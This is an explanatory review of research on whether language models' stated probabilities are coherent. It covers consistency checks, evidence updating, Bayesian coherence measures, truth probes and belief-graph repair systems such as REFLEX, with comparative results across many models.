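In one kind of item, a news source has made a report, and the prompt states how often its past reports were right. The model has to judge whether the source is careful or careless. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "careful", and assigns the reported claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's probability should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

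If the model gives 0.80 when asked directly, it violates the law of total probability but still passes the static check. "The source is careful and the claim is true" entails "the claim is true", and the model assigns them credences of 0.54 and 0.80. It would fail the static check only if its direct answer were below 0.54, whereas the law allows exactly one answer.

Potash asked every question in a separate call and measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.74 are 0.34 apart, and near 50% a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some items in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persisted when the wording changed.

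| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two gap columns use different kinds of average. The persistent gap gives large errors more weight, so it can be the larger of the two, as with DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For the other three models, it could be zero.

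GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scattered as the wording changed, so averaging several of them would help. Gemini's answers were often inconsistent in the same direction regardless of wording, which averaging can't fix.

Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and when the same model reasoned for longer about a reworded question, its gap was no smaller. This is compatible with the benefit Filbry and colleagues found, because Potash never turned reasoning off. A calculation may require some reasoning without always benefiting from more.

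Answers with larger gaps also tended to be less accurate. Potash had the correct probability for every item, and within each model, answers with gaps above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with gaps of 0.1 or less. Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A user can therefore use the gap to spot some unreliable answers without knowing the right ones.

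### Where failures remain

Almost all the models Potash tested passed the simple checks, such as the one for negation. They also came close to satisfying the law of total probability on synthetic items, where the prompt supplied every number. No model's average gap on those items exceeded 0.055.

The largest failures came from claims with several linked parts, in prompts that described the evidence in words such as "usually" instead of numbers. On these, Gemini's average gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. The models seem to have difficulty combining several uncertain judgments. Vague wording wasn't the main cause, because Gemini's gap was only 0.075 and Haiku's 0.110 on a simpler task with similar wording, diagnosing which of three faults a machine had.

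A claim made up of several parts entails each of them, so a model that overrates the whole claim may rate it as more likely than one of its parts. Haiku tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than its judgments of the parts supported, but Gemini tended to give it a lower one, so a single bias in favour of detailed stories can't explain both results.

The models Potash tested passed simple checks in separate calls, whereas the models that Filbry and colleagues tested often failed them in separate chats. Potash's models are newer and may just be better. Another likely reason is that each of Potash's prompts contained the same records, so a model could work out matching answers each time. A question about Nvidia's share price comes with no such records, so the model has to make a new estimate in each chat. Neither study tested GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 on forecasts like that,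 so these two models' good results may not extend to questions where the prompt supplies no evidence.

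## Does a model's confidence fall when it is given a consequence?

A model's confidence probably does fall sometimes when it is given a consequence, but nobody seems to have measured how often. There appears to be no published experiment in which a language model is told that a strict consequence of a claim is true and then asked about the claim again. In the closest experiments, which give models other kinds of evidence, confidence usually moves the right way on average, but some individual answers move the wrong way. For three models in a recent test, between 7% and 17% of the sentences that should have raised confidence lowered it instead.

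The missing experiment would be easy to run because researchers have already written many pairs of claims and consequences for static checks. Studies of updating mostly use other material, such as sentences people have labelled as supporting a claim, explanations of the answer to a question, or premises that imply the claim.

### Evidence that supports a claim without following from it

Jhang comes closest to an update check on current models. Each test item contains a situation, a claim about it, and two extra sentences, one that makes the claim more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely.

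In all 15 model set-ups, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. This figure averages the rise after the strengthening sentence and the fall after the weakening one, so a model could score well even if its probability fell after every strengthening sentence. For example, a model that started at 60%, then gave 55% after the strengthening sentence and 15% after the weakening one, would score 20 points, the average of −5 and 45. The models didn't generally behave like this. In seven of the set-ups, strengthening sentences raised the probability by an average of 14.4 to 27.9 points.

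Individual answers were less reliable than the averages suggest.

| Model | Moved the right way | Didn't move | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 83% | 8% | 9% |

Confidence fell in 7% to 17% of cases when the models were given a strengthening sentence. Not all of these falls are mistakes, because some of the labels are questionable. Jhang judged 20 similar items without seeing their labels and agreed with 17 of the labels, but saw no effect in two items and the opposite effect in one. Chance must also account for some of the falls, especially in the two smaller models, whose answers varied more when Jhang repeated a question.

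These rates may not hold for strict consequences, which are guaranteed if the claim is true. Umbrellas support the claim that it has rained, but it can rain without anybody carrying one. A model might do better with strict consequences because the connection is clearer. It might also appear to do worse if the consequences were already nearly certain, because the correct rise in confidence would be too small to detect.

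Kim and colleagues tested older models on questions about science, trivia and arithmetic. The supporting evidence was an explanation that led to the right answer, such as the worked solution to an arithmetic problem. The conflicting evidence was the same explanation with its sentences replaced by false counterparts. A mixed version kept the original explanation and added false counterparts of half its sentences. The table gives the models' average stated confidence.

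| Questions | Model | No evidence | Supporting | Conflicting | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-3.5 | 0.851 | 0.943 | 0.827 | 0.945 |
| Science | GPT-4o | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.875 | 0.977 |
| Trivia | GPT-3.5 | 0.827 | 0.922 | 0.797 | 0.925 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.866 | 0.926 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 | 0.740 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4o | 0.924 | 0.991 | 0.883 | 0.957 |

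Supporting evidence raised average confidence in all six rows. Conflicting evidence lowered it in five, but only GPT-4o's reduction was statistically significant. The exception was GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, whose confidence rose from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The false working probably led it to a wrong answer that it reported with high confidence. The rise doesn't show that the model became more confident in its original answer, because the claim had changed.

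Kim and colleagues also gave the models only about half of each explanation. Average confidence rose in five of the six rows and fell from 0.915 to 0.909 in the sixth, GPT-4o on trivia. Even a reliable fall wouldn't violate the rule about true consequences, because half an explanation is more like a single premise than a consequence.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

The wording of the evidence can change the direction of an update as well as its size. When Jhang replaced "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that", more answers moved the wrong way. The rate rose from 14.6% to 17.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B and from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol. It also rose in four other set-ups, which used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

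Doubt about the speaker can't explain this by itself. A listener who isn't sure whether to believe a report should change their confidence in the same direction as someone who knows it is true, but by less. To move the other way, the listener would have to infer something from the fact that the speaker said it, as the parent did when the teacher said "some". A model's answers might reflect the same kind of inference, or the new wording might make them more erratic.

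The models also didn't discount all reports equally. Under the "someone said" wording, OLMo-2-7B's average rise after strengthening sentences shrank from 14.4 points to 4.7, while its average fall after weakening sentences stayed at about 26 points. For gpt-6.1-sol, the rise shrank by a tenth and the fall by a third. Jhang noticed these patterns after seeing the results and presents them as exploratory. If they are real, an update check that used the "someone said" wording could make OLMo-2-7B look unable to learn from true consequences, when it was discounting strengthening sentences attributed to an unnamed speaker.

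*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models gave more weight to a number in an arithmetic task when a user stated it than when a tool returned it. Telling a model that Priya will sleep in France may therefore have a different effect from letting it find her hotel booking with a tool.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the probability a model gives to a belief that a remark suggests but doesn't entail, then measuring it again after the speaker withdraws the suggestion. For example, a teacher might say, "Some students passed", and then add, "In fact, all of them did." A model that understands both remarks should become more confident that not everyone passed after the first, then drop that belief after the second. Before attributing a fall in confidence to faulty reasoning, a tester could use such items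 to check whether the model infers unstated suggestions from the way evidence is worded.

### Comparing an update with the model's own probabilities

Jhang's labels show whether a model's confidence should rise or fall, but not by how much. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, calculate the amount using the model's own probabilities. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They use token probabilities to measure how likely each name is before and after the evidence, and how likely the evidence is to follow each name.

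Suppose that the evidence is four times as likely to follow "Jane Austen" as "William Shakespeare". By Bayes' theorem, the odds on Austen should then become four times as high. If they go from even to only 2 to 1, the model has moved in the right direction but not far enough. For two possible answers c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the expected and observed updates are

$$\text{expected} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

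$$\text{observed} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities over a dataset, which here contains 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and answer pair. A coefficient of 1 means the observed updates are exactly proportional to the expected ones.

Imran and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, with up to about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. But even in the best of the ten models they list individually, only 76% of updates went in the direction the model's own probabilities implied. The updates were also too small. The slope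 between observed and expected updates ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 for these ten models, compared with an ideal of 1.

In 2023, by contrast, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They blamed the "reversal curse", a tendency of models that have learned "A is B" not to learn "B is A". Imran and colleagues reply that this tendency should have spoiled their own results too, and suggest that the earlier study used the wrong kind of metric. It measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for expressing stronger opinions.

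| | Expected updates | Observed updates | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.2 and −0.2 | −0.1 and +0.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Model B | +4 and −4 | +2 and −2 | 2 | +1 |

Model A always moves in the wrong direction but has the smaller error because it hardly moves. This makes the explanation plausible, though the two studies also tested different models with different questions. Correlation also has a weakness as a measure, since model B gets a perfect score despite moving only half as far as it should.

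The coefficient would need changes before it could test strict consequences. If a claim entails E, the probability that E is true given the claim is 1. Imran and colleagues instead use the probability that E is the next text after the claim, which can be tiny even when E is certain to be true. For example, "My favourite author is Jane Austen" entails "My favourite author is a woman", but people rarely add the second sentence because readers already know Austen was a woman. They might be more likely to add it after naming an obscure author called A. Harwood. The expected update would then favour Harwood, and a model would score higher on the coefficient if it became less confident in Austen after learning that the favourite author is a woman.

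### When the evidence entails the claim

Some studies give the model evidence that entails the claim, rather than a consequence of it, so confidence in the claim should rise to 1. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on Llama 2 and an early version of OLMo. One prompt describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" and then presents the statement "The children are wet." A probe estimates whether the model represents the second statement as correct.

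The premise effect is the probability that the probe gives to the statement after the premise, minus the probability it gives without the premise. Schouten and colleagues use this to define a score for movement in the wrong direction:

$$\text{wrong-direction score} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ -\text{premise effect}) & \text{if the premise entails the statement} \\ \max(0,\ \text{premise effect}) & \text{if the premise contradicts it} \end{cases}$$

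The first line is the same as the update check's score, but with a premise in place of a consequence.

Four more scores measure other kinds of inconsistency. Each is a change in probability divided by the premise effect, so a score of 1 means the change was as large as the effect of the real premise.

| What the prompt contains | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Random letters instead of the premise | Any change in the statement's probability |
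| An unrelated premise | Any change in the statement's probability |
| The premise, described as incorrect | Movement in the same direction as when the prompt calls the premise correct |
| The premise, described as correct or as incorrect | The difference between the two resulting probabilities |

No model can get zero on both of the last two, because a model that relies on the prompt should respond differently when the prompt labels the premise incorrect, while a model that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true should ignore the label. Schouten and colleagues found that OLMo's later layers depended more on the prompt's wording after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. That dependence would help in an update check, where the model has to accept that the consequence is true.

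The average probabilities mostly moved in the right direction. With one of the best probes on Llama 2 7B, the average for school science statements rose from 0.50 to 0.92 after premises that entailed them and fell to 0.10 after premises that contradicted them. The wrong-direction scores don't appear alongside these averages, so it is unclear how many individual statements moved the wrong way.

The same probe also responded to text that should have had no effect. Random letters changed the probability about half as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it slightly more than random letters did. For many of the probes whose training examples contained no premises, random letters had about as much effect as real premises. An update check with such a probe would therefore need an irrelevant sentence as a control.

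Some probes also failed to distinguish a premise from its denial. For statements about pictures, one probe on Llama 2 7B gave an average of 0.50 without the premise, 0.62 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.72 when the prompt called it incorrect. The last two averages should be in the opposite order, since children, for example, are more likely to be wet if they are playing in water.

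Another probe shifted far in the wrong direction on Llama 2 13B. Its average probability fell from 0.49 to 0.28 for entailed statements and rose from 0.49 to 0.71 for contradicted ones. Its accuracy was only 12%, so reversing all its answers would have made it 88% accurate. The most likely explanation is that the probe had true and false reversed. It was trained without labels to separate statements from their negations, so nothing in the training showed which side was "true". The model may have handled the premises well despite the large fall in the probe's probability for entailed statements.

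Schouten and colleagues also edited Llama 2 13B's activations. When they moved its representation of a true premise towards "false", the probabilities of statements the premise entailed fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and those of statements it contradicted rose. This suggests that the model uses the information these probes measure when it judges related statements, which makes probes more credible as a readout.

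Researchers could use the picture items to test how a model updates its confidence by swapping the two statements. They would measure the model's confidence that four children are playing in water, then tell it that the children are wet and measure again. They would first have to discard pairs in which the claim doesn't guarantee the supposed consequence. This pair has that problem, since children can play in water in waterproof clothes and stay dry.

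### Learning a new fact through training

A model can learn from a change to its weights as well as from its prompt. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes a method for editing a model so that it accepts a statement it had wrongly rejected. The edits raised the model's accuracy on consequences of those statements from 58.3% to 75.5%. This test goes from a claim to its consequences, which is the reverse of an update check.

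Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied how a new fact affects the rest of a model's beliefs. They trained small models from scratch on texts in an artificial language that can only describe the order of 200 items. We can read its sentences as "Ana is younger than Ben" or "Ben is older than Ana". To measure a model's credence in the first sentence, they hid the word for "younger" and took the probability the model assigned to that word.

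The models first trained on texts by simulated authors who agreed about part of the order and disagreed about the rest. The models then wrote texts of their own and trained on those. Betz and Richardson then introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the simulated authors had agreed on, and tracked the models' credences in about a thousand other sentences.

They tested for two kinds of agreement, where E is the new sentence and H is any other:

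$$P_{\text{after}}(H) = P_{\text{after}}(H \mid E)$$

$$P_{\text{after}}(H) = P_{\text{before}}(H \mid E)$$

The second equation is conditioning. The first is weaker, because a model can satisfy it by changing the wrong credence. Suppose a model gives 0.2 to H and 0.7 to H given E. When it learns E, it should raise its credence in H to 0.7. But it could also satisfy the first equation by lowering its credence in H given E to 0.2 and leaving its credence in H unchanged.

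The models came to accept the new sentence almost completely, and their credences in other sentences moved towards the values that conditioning requires, but their conditional credences also changed. Betz and Richardson say the models are at most "noisy Bayesian agents". These results depended on training the models on texts they had written themselves. When the models trained instead on the new sentence and a sample of their old beliefs, their credences became uninformative and inconsistent.

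In a separate test, giving the models premises that entailed a sentence nearly always raised their credence in it, but that credence often stayed well below 1 if a model had strongly disbelieved the sentence beforehand.

The artificial language is too simple for a proper update check. "Ana is younger than Ben" entails only "Ben is older than Ana", which means the same thing. A claim with a weaker consequence would need at least two sentences, such as "Ana is younger than Ben, and Ben is younger than Cal". But Betz and Richardson's method can measure credence in only one sentence at a time.

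This problem does not arise if the model is already certain that Ben is younger than Cal. "Ana is younger than Ben" then implies "Ana is younger than Cal", so learning that Ana is younger than Cal should never lower the model's credence that she is younger than Ben. Such cases would be rare in Betz and Richardson's data, because with 200 items, only about 2% of randomly chosen sentences share exactly one item with the new fact. The published averages combine these sentences with all the others.

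### Beliefs that survive a supposition

Dies and colleagues test how stable a model's beliefs are when it considers them alongside other statements. They use probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each statement, the probe divides a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "neither", where "neither" covers statements about made-up things, such as the location of a nonexistent city. A model counts as believing a statement if "true" gets the largest share. The belief threshold, t, is the smallest "true" share among the model's beliefs.

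To find out whether a belief P survives a statement x, they apply a similar probe to the sentence "Given x, P". Graded belief stability is the proportion of statements for which it does:

$$\text{stability}(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which the "true" share of "Given } x, P\text{" is above } t}{\text{number of statements } x \text{ tried}}$$

The test covers every x that the model doesn't reject, except P itself. A stability of 0.9 means that the belief stays above the threshold under 90% of these suppositions. Beliefs about city locations were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

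Dies and colleagues then matched pairs of beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's answers with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" Confidence in the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were mostly small, and only 11 were clearly above zero. The experiment wasn't an update check, because the challenges contained no new facts and the measure counted rises in confidence as well as falls.

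The stability scores look more like one, because "Given Priya will sleep in France, Priya will sleep in Lyon" seems to ask for P(H|E). But they leave out a step of the calculation. Suppose that a model has credence 0.4 in Lyon and 0.8 in France. Dies and colleagues treat a conditional as "neither" when its first part is false, which gives these shares:

| Where Priya sleeps | Credence | "Given France, Lyon" |
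|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.4 | True |
| Elsewhere in France | 0.4 | False |
| Outside France | 0.2 | Neither |

The "true" share is 0.4, the same as the original credence in Lyon. To get P(H|E), we set aside the "neither" cases and divide by what remains, which gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. Without this division, a coherent system's score can't exceed its original credence, because the conditional is true exactly when P is true and x isn't false, and these cases can't outnumber the cases in which P is true.

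The score can therefore fall a long way when the conditional probability hasn't changed. Suppose the model has credence 0.6 that Priya will read a novel tonight, and that this has nothing to do with where she sleeps. The "true" share of "Given Priya will read a novel, Priya will sleep in Lyon" is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the "false" share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Dividing the "true" share by the sum of the two gives 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4, the model's original credence that she will sleep in Lyon. The fall from 0.4 to 0.24 reflects doubt about the novel and doesn't violate the rule about true consequences.

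If P entails x, a coherent system should leave the score unchanged, because P is never true when x is false. A fall in the score would then be a sign of incoherence, but it wouldn't show that the conditional probability had fallen. If the shares for "Given France, Lyon" were 0.35 true, 0.25 false and 0.40 neither, the score would be 0.05 below the original credence, but the conditional probability would be 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58, well above the original credence.

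Dies and colleagues left out the division so that they could compare the scores directly with the belief threshold, and so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. That is reasonable for a measure of stability. Their probes rarely satisfy the coherence conditions exactly anyway. At most 0.21% of pairs met all the conditions in any combination of model and subject, though reaching coherence typically required changing each probability by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

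They also tried a second method that includes the division. It applies a probe to "x and P", estimates the share of each combination of true, false and neither for the two statements, and calculates the conditional probability from those shares. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, but the second gave stability scores much closer to 1. It is the better starting point for an update check, and the existing data may contain suitable pairs. For example, "The city of Surat is located in India" entails that Surat is not located in the Dominican Republic, and the city statements include negative ones like this. Researchers could pick out such pairs and count how often the conditional probability falls below the original credence.

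## How do belief graphs turn implications into revisions?

A belief graph links statements by the implications between them and records how confident a model is in each. If the model accepts a claim but rejects something the claim implies, a separate program looks for the least disruptive way to remove the conflict, which may be to drop the claim. Maya did much the same when she saw that her family tree implied a trillion ancestors. In both cases, the revision comes from discovering an implication, not from learning that a consequence is true.

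The systems that established the method between 2021 and 2023 used models far weaker than today's. Their scores are outdated, but researchers still build on their approach.

### How REFLEX builds a graph

REFLEX, the system that Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2023, answers multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it even colder. REFLEX turns each option into a statement and builds one graph around all three:

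1. It asks the model for statements that together entail an option. For "heating ice will leave a puddle", the model produced one statement that heating ice melts it and another that melting ice results in a puddle.
2. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the statements really do entail the option.
3. It adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true.
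4. It repeats these steps for the new statements, up to five levels deep.
5. It requires at least one option to be true and adds a weaker rule against accepting more than one.

REFLEX then passes the graph to a MaxSAT solver, which labels every statement true or false so that the total weight of the broken constraints is as low as possible. The model's own beliefs count as constraints too, and overruling a belief adds more weight if the model was more confident in it.

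In the ice example, the model believed both statements about melting and accepted that they entail a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. Here the two statements together serve as the claim, and the puddle is their consequence. The solver kept both statements and correctly changed the conclusion to true.

Because the model's confidence figures bunch near 0 and 1, Kassner and colleagues rescaled them to get the penalties, much more severely for implications than for statements. With their settings, a raw confidence of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 0.91 for a statement and 0.71 for an implication. A raw confidence of 0.90 gives 0.41 and 0.03. An implication therefore has little influence unless the model is almost certain of it.

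### Finding the cheapest repair

Suppose a model believes that Anna has a beagle (H) and denies that she has a dog (E). The penalty is 0.6 for overruling the belief, 0.9 for overruling the denial, and 0.8 for breaking the rule that beagles are dogs. The solver compares the four combinations of true and false for H and E.

| Beagle | Dog | What has to give | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | The rule | 0.8 |
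| False | False | The belief in the beagle | 0.6 |
| True | True | The denial of the dog | 0.9 |
| False | True | The belief and the denial | 1.5 |

The cheapest repair is to drop the beagle.

This drop is legitimate because nobody has told the model that Anna has a dog. The model's confidence that she has one was already low, and the rule makes that a reason to lower its confidence that she has a beagle. As the proof for "not A, or B" showed, learning such a rule alone can never raise confidence in the claim.

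The same implication can lead to a different repair if the penalties change. If the penalty for overruling the belief about the beagle were 1.0, the solver would break the rule instead, and REFLEX would then delete the rule from the graph. If the penalty for breaking the rule also rose, say to 1.2, the solver would accept that Anna has a dog, because that would have the lowest penalty.

### What a true-or-false label hides

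Probabilities show more than labels do. Take two independent statements, H and E, each with probability 1/2. The four combinations of true and false are equally likely. Adding the rule "H implies E" removes the one where H is true and E is false. H is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. E is true in two of them, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

If the system then learns that E is true, two possibilities remain. H is true in one of them, so its probability goes back up to 1/2, which is correct, as was the earlier drop.

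A solver that returns only "true" or "false" does not show this recovery. If H had started at 0.48, its probability would have fallen to 0.32 and then returned to 0.48, but the solver would have labelled it false throughout.

Labels can also exaggerate a fall in confidence. In REFLEX's graphs, each combination of true and false labels has a weight of e<sup>−cost</sup>, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The beagle example then looks like this.

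| Stage | Probability that Anna has a beagle | Solver's label |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the rule | 0.65 | True |
| After adding the rule | 0.53 | False |
| After also learning that she has a dog | 0.65 | True |

After the rule is in place, the solver chooses "no beagle and no dog" because it is the most probable combination, at 0.34. But the two combinations that include a beagle have a total probability of 0.53, so the solver has rejected a statement that is more likely than not according to the graph. The label recovers in the last row only if the system has kept the original penalties. A system that stored only "no beagle" would have no basis for revising that label when given the information about the dog.

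### What the repairs achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on 1,623 questions from three datasets, using graphs that had over 350 nodes and 80 constraints per question on average. They measured consistency with a yes-or-no version of the static check. They took all the rules whose premises the system believed and calculated the share whose conclusion it also believed.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
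|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain in consistency is unsurprising, because the solver is designed to remove violations of these same rules. Accuracy is a more independent test, and it hardly changed. REFLEX's main benefit was that each answer came with an explanation the system as a whole accepted.

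REFLEX's gain came more from the rules about negation than from the implications. On a separate set of EntailmentBank questions, the model alone scored 87.5% and REFLEX 96.1%. Hiding the implications from the solver lowered REFLEX's score to 93.8%, while hiding the rules about negation lowered it to 90.4%.

### The systems behind REFLEX

REFLEX combined ideas from four earlier systems. In the oldest, *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), people supplied the implications. It contained 1,836 of them, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other. Kassner and colleagues asked a question-answering model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

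Checking implications works well for correcting a model that answers yes too often, because false claims tend to conflict with its other beliefs. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate". Over the whole test, the solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and the F1 score, which penalises both accepting false statements and missing true ones, from 69.3% to 85.8%. The solver started from Macaw's original answers each time, so a belief it had rejected could return. REFLEX had the model write the implications as well as the beliefs.

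Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, had already replaced the hand-written rules with a second model trained to predict whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. On the BeliefBank questions, their system, ConCoRD, raised the F1 score of the same size of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914, compared with 0.862 for the hand-written rules. ConCoRD may have done better because it ignores any relation in which its second model has low confidence. It compares only the answers a model has already given, whereas REFLEX also prompts the model for new statements that bear on them.

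Maieutic prompting generates new statements. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to explain why a statement was true and why it was false, then to do the same for each explanation. They kept only branches ending in a statement that the model accepted while rejecting its negation, or the reverse. A solver then chose the best set of truth values for a tree containing the original statement and at most 18 explanations. Accuracy on three sets of true-or-false questions was 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2%, about 9 to 11 points above the best rival prompting method on each. Unlike REFLEX, maieutic prompting doesn't check whether the model accepts the implications in the tree, and it allows only one premise per implication.

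REFLEX took that check from Entailer, the model it runs on. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) trained a model to work backwards from an answer to premises that entail it, then asked the model whether the premises were true and whether they entailed the answer. People judged that over 70% of the resulting chains clearly showed how the answer followed, and accuracy didn't fall. REFLEX added the negations, put all the possible answers in one graph and let a solver override the model's judgments.

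### Claims with many consequences

A claim's probability can fall in a belief graph just because the graph includes more of its consequences. If a claim and its consequences all start at probability 1/2 with no links between them, adding a rule that the claim implies one consequence lowers the claim to 1/3. Adding rules for three consequences lowers it to 1/9, and for five to 1/33. A drop like this would be right for a claim that five separate coins will all land heads, but wrong for "Anna has a beagle", because its consequences overlap. If Anna has a dog, she also has a mammal and an animal.

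Mitchell and colleagues noticed a related problem. A claim with many consequences is likely to have a few that the model rejects by mistake. Each rejection counts against the claim, while the consequences the model accepts add no support. They therefore changed the weights to favour combinations in which the claim and its consequence are both true. If the second model gives an implication a probability of p, the weights are as follows:

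| Claim | Consequence | Original weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | 1 |
| True | False | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| False | Either | 1 | √(1 − p) |

In the earlier two-statement graph with p = 0.96, discovering the implication lowers confidence in the claim from 0.50 to 0.34 under the original weights, but raises it to 0.72 under the corrected weights. Learning that the consequence is true then raises it further, to 0.83. With the corrected weights, discovering the implication lowers confidence in the claim only if confidence in the consequence started below 1/6. This resembles the case of Lena, the scientist whose theory gained or lost support depending on whether she expected the result it predicted.

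Unlike Lena, the formula doesn't take into account why the implication holds, so it would also favour a claim whose connection to an expected consequence is trivial. In practice, the correction raised the larger Macaw model's F1 score from 0.886 to 0.931. It usually helped on questions about images too, though it slightly lowered accuracy in one of four tests.

### Descendants in 2026

Recent systems apply the idea to longer tasks. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a set of facts and several related questions to answer with "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". Their system translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the system prompts the model to make a small revision. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets free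 of contradictions rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

This check misses incoherence that involves an answer of "unknown", because that answer commits the model to nothing. A model could answer "entailed" for "Priya will sleep in Lyon" and "unknown" for "Priya will sleep in France" and still pass. The repair also favors earlier answers, so which belief it keeps can depend on the order of the questions.

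*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, October 2026) uses probabilities instead of labels to estimate whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, has succeeded. A language model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a software repair, these might be "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The model rates each part separately against the record of what the agent did, and the system multiplies the ratings. Every part is a consequence of the claim, and a product of probabilities can't exceed any of them, so the result always passes a static check against those ratings.

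The table shows calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate among runs with similar confidence. All figures are for the model Qwen3.8-27B. "Rescaled" means King and colleagues adjusted the model's direct answers with a single number fitted on other tasks.

| Tasks | Agents' success rate | Asked directly | Asked directly, rescaled | Reasoning graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
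| Software repairs | 73% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Office workflows | 39% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Long tasks with supplied instructions | 49% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The graphs gave the best estimates, but much of their advantage on the last two sets came from lowering confidence overall, which simple rescaling could also do. They weren't clearly better at telling successes from failures. On software repairs, a successful run had a 57% chance of getting a higher rating than a failed one with the graphs, compared with 66% when the model answered directly.

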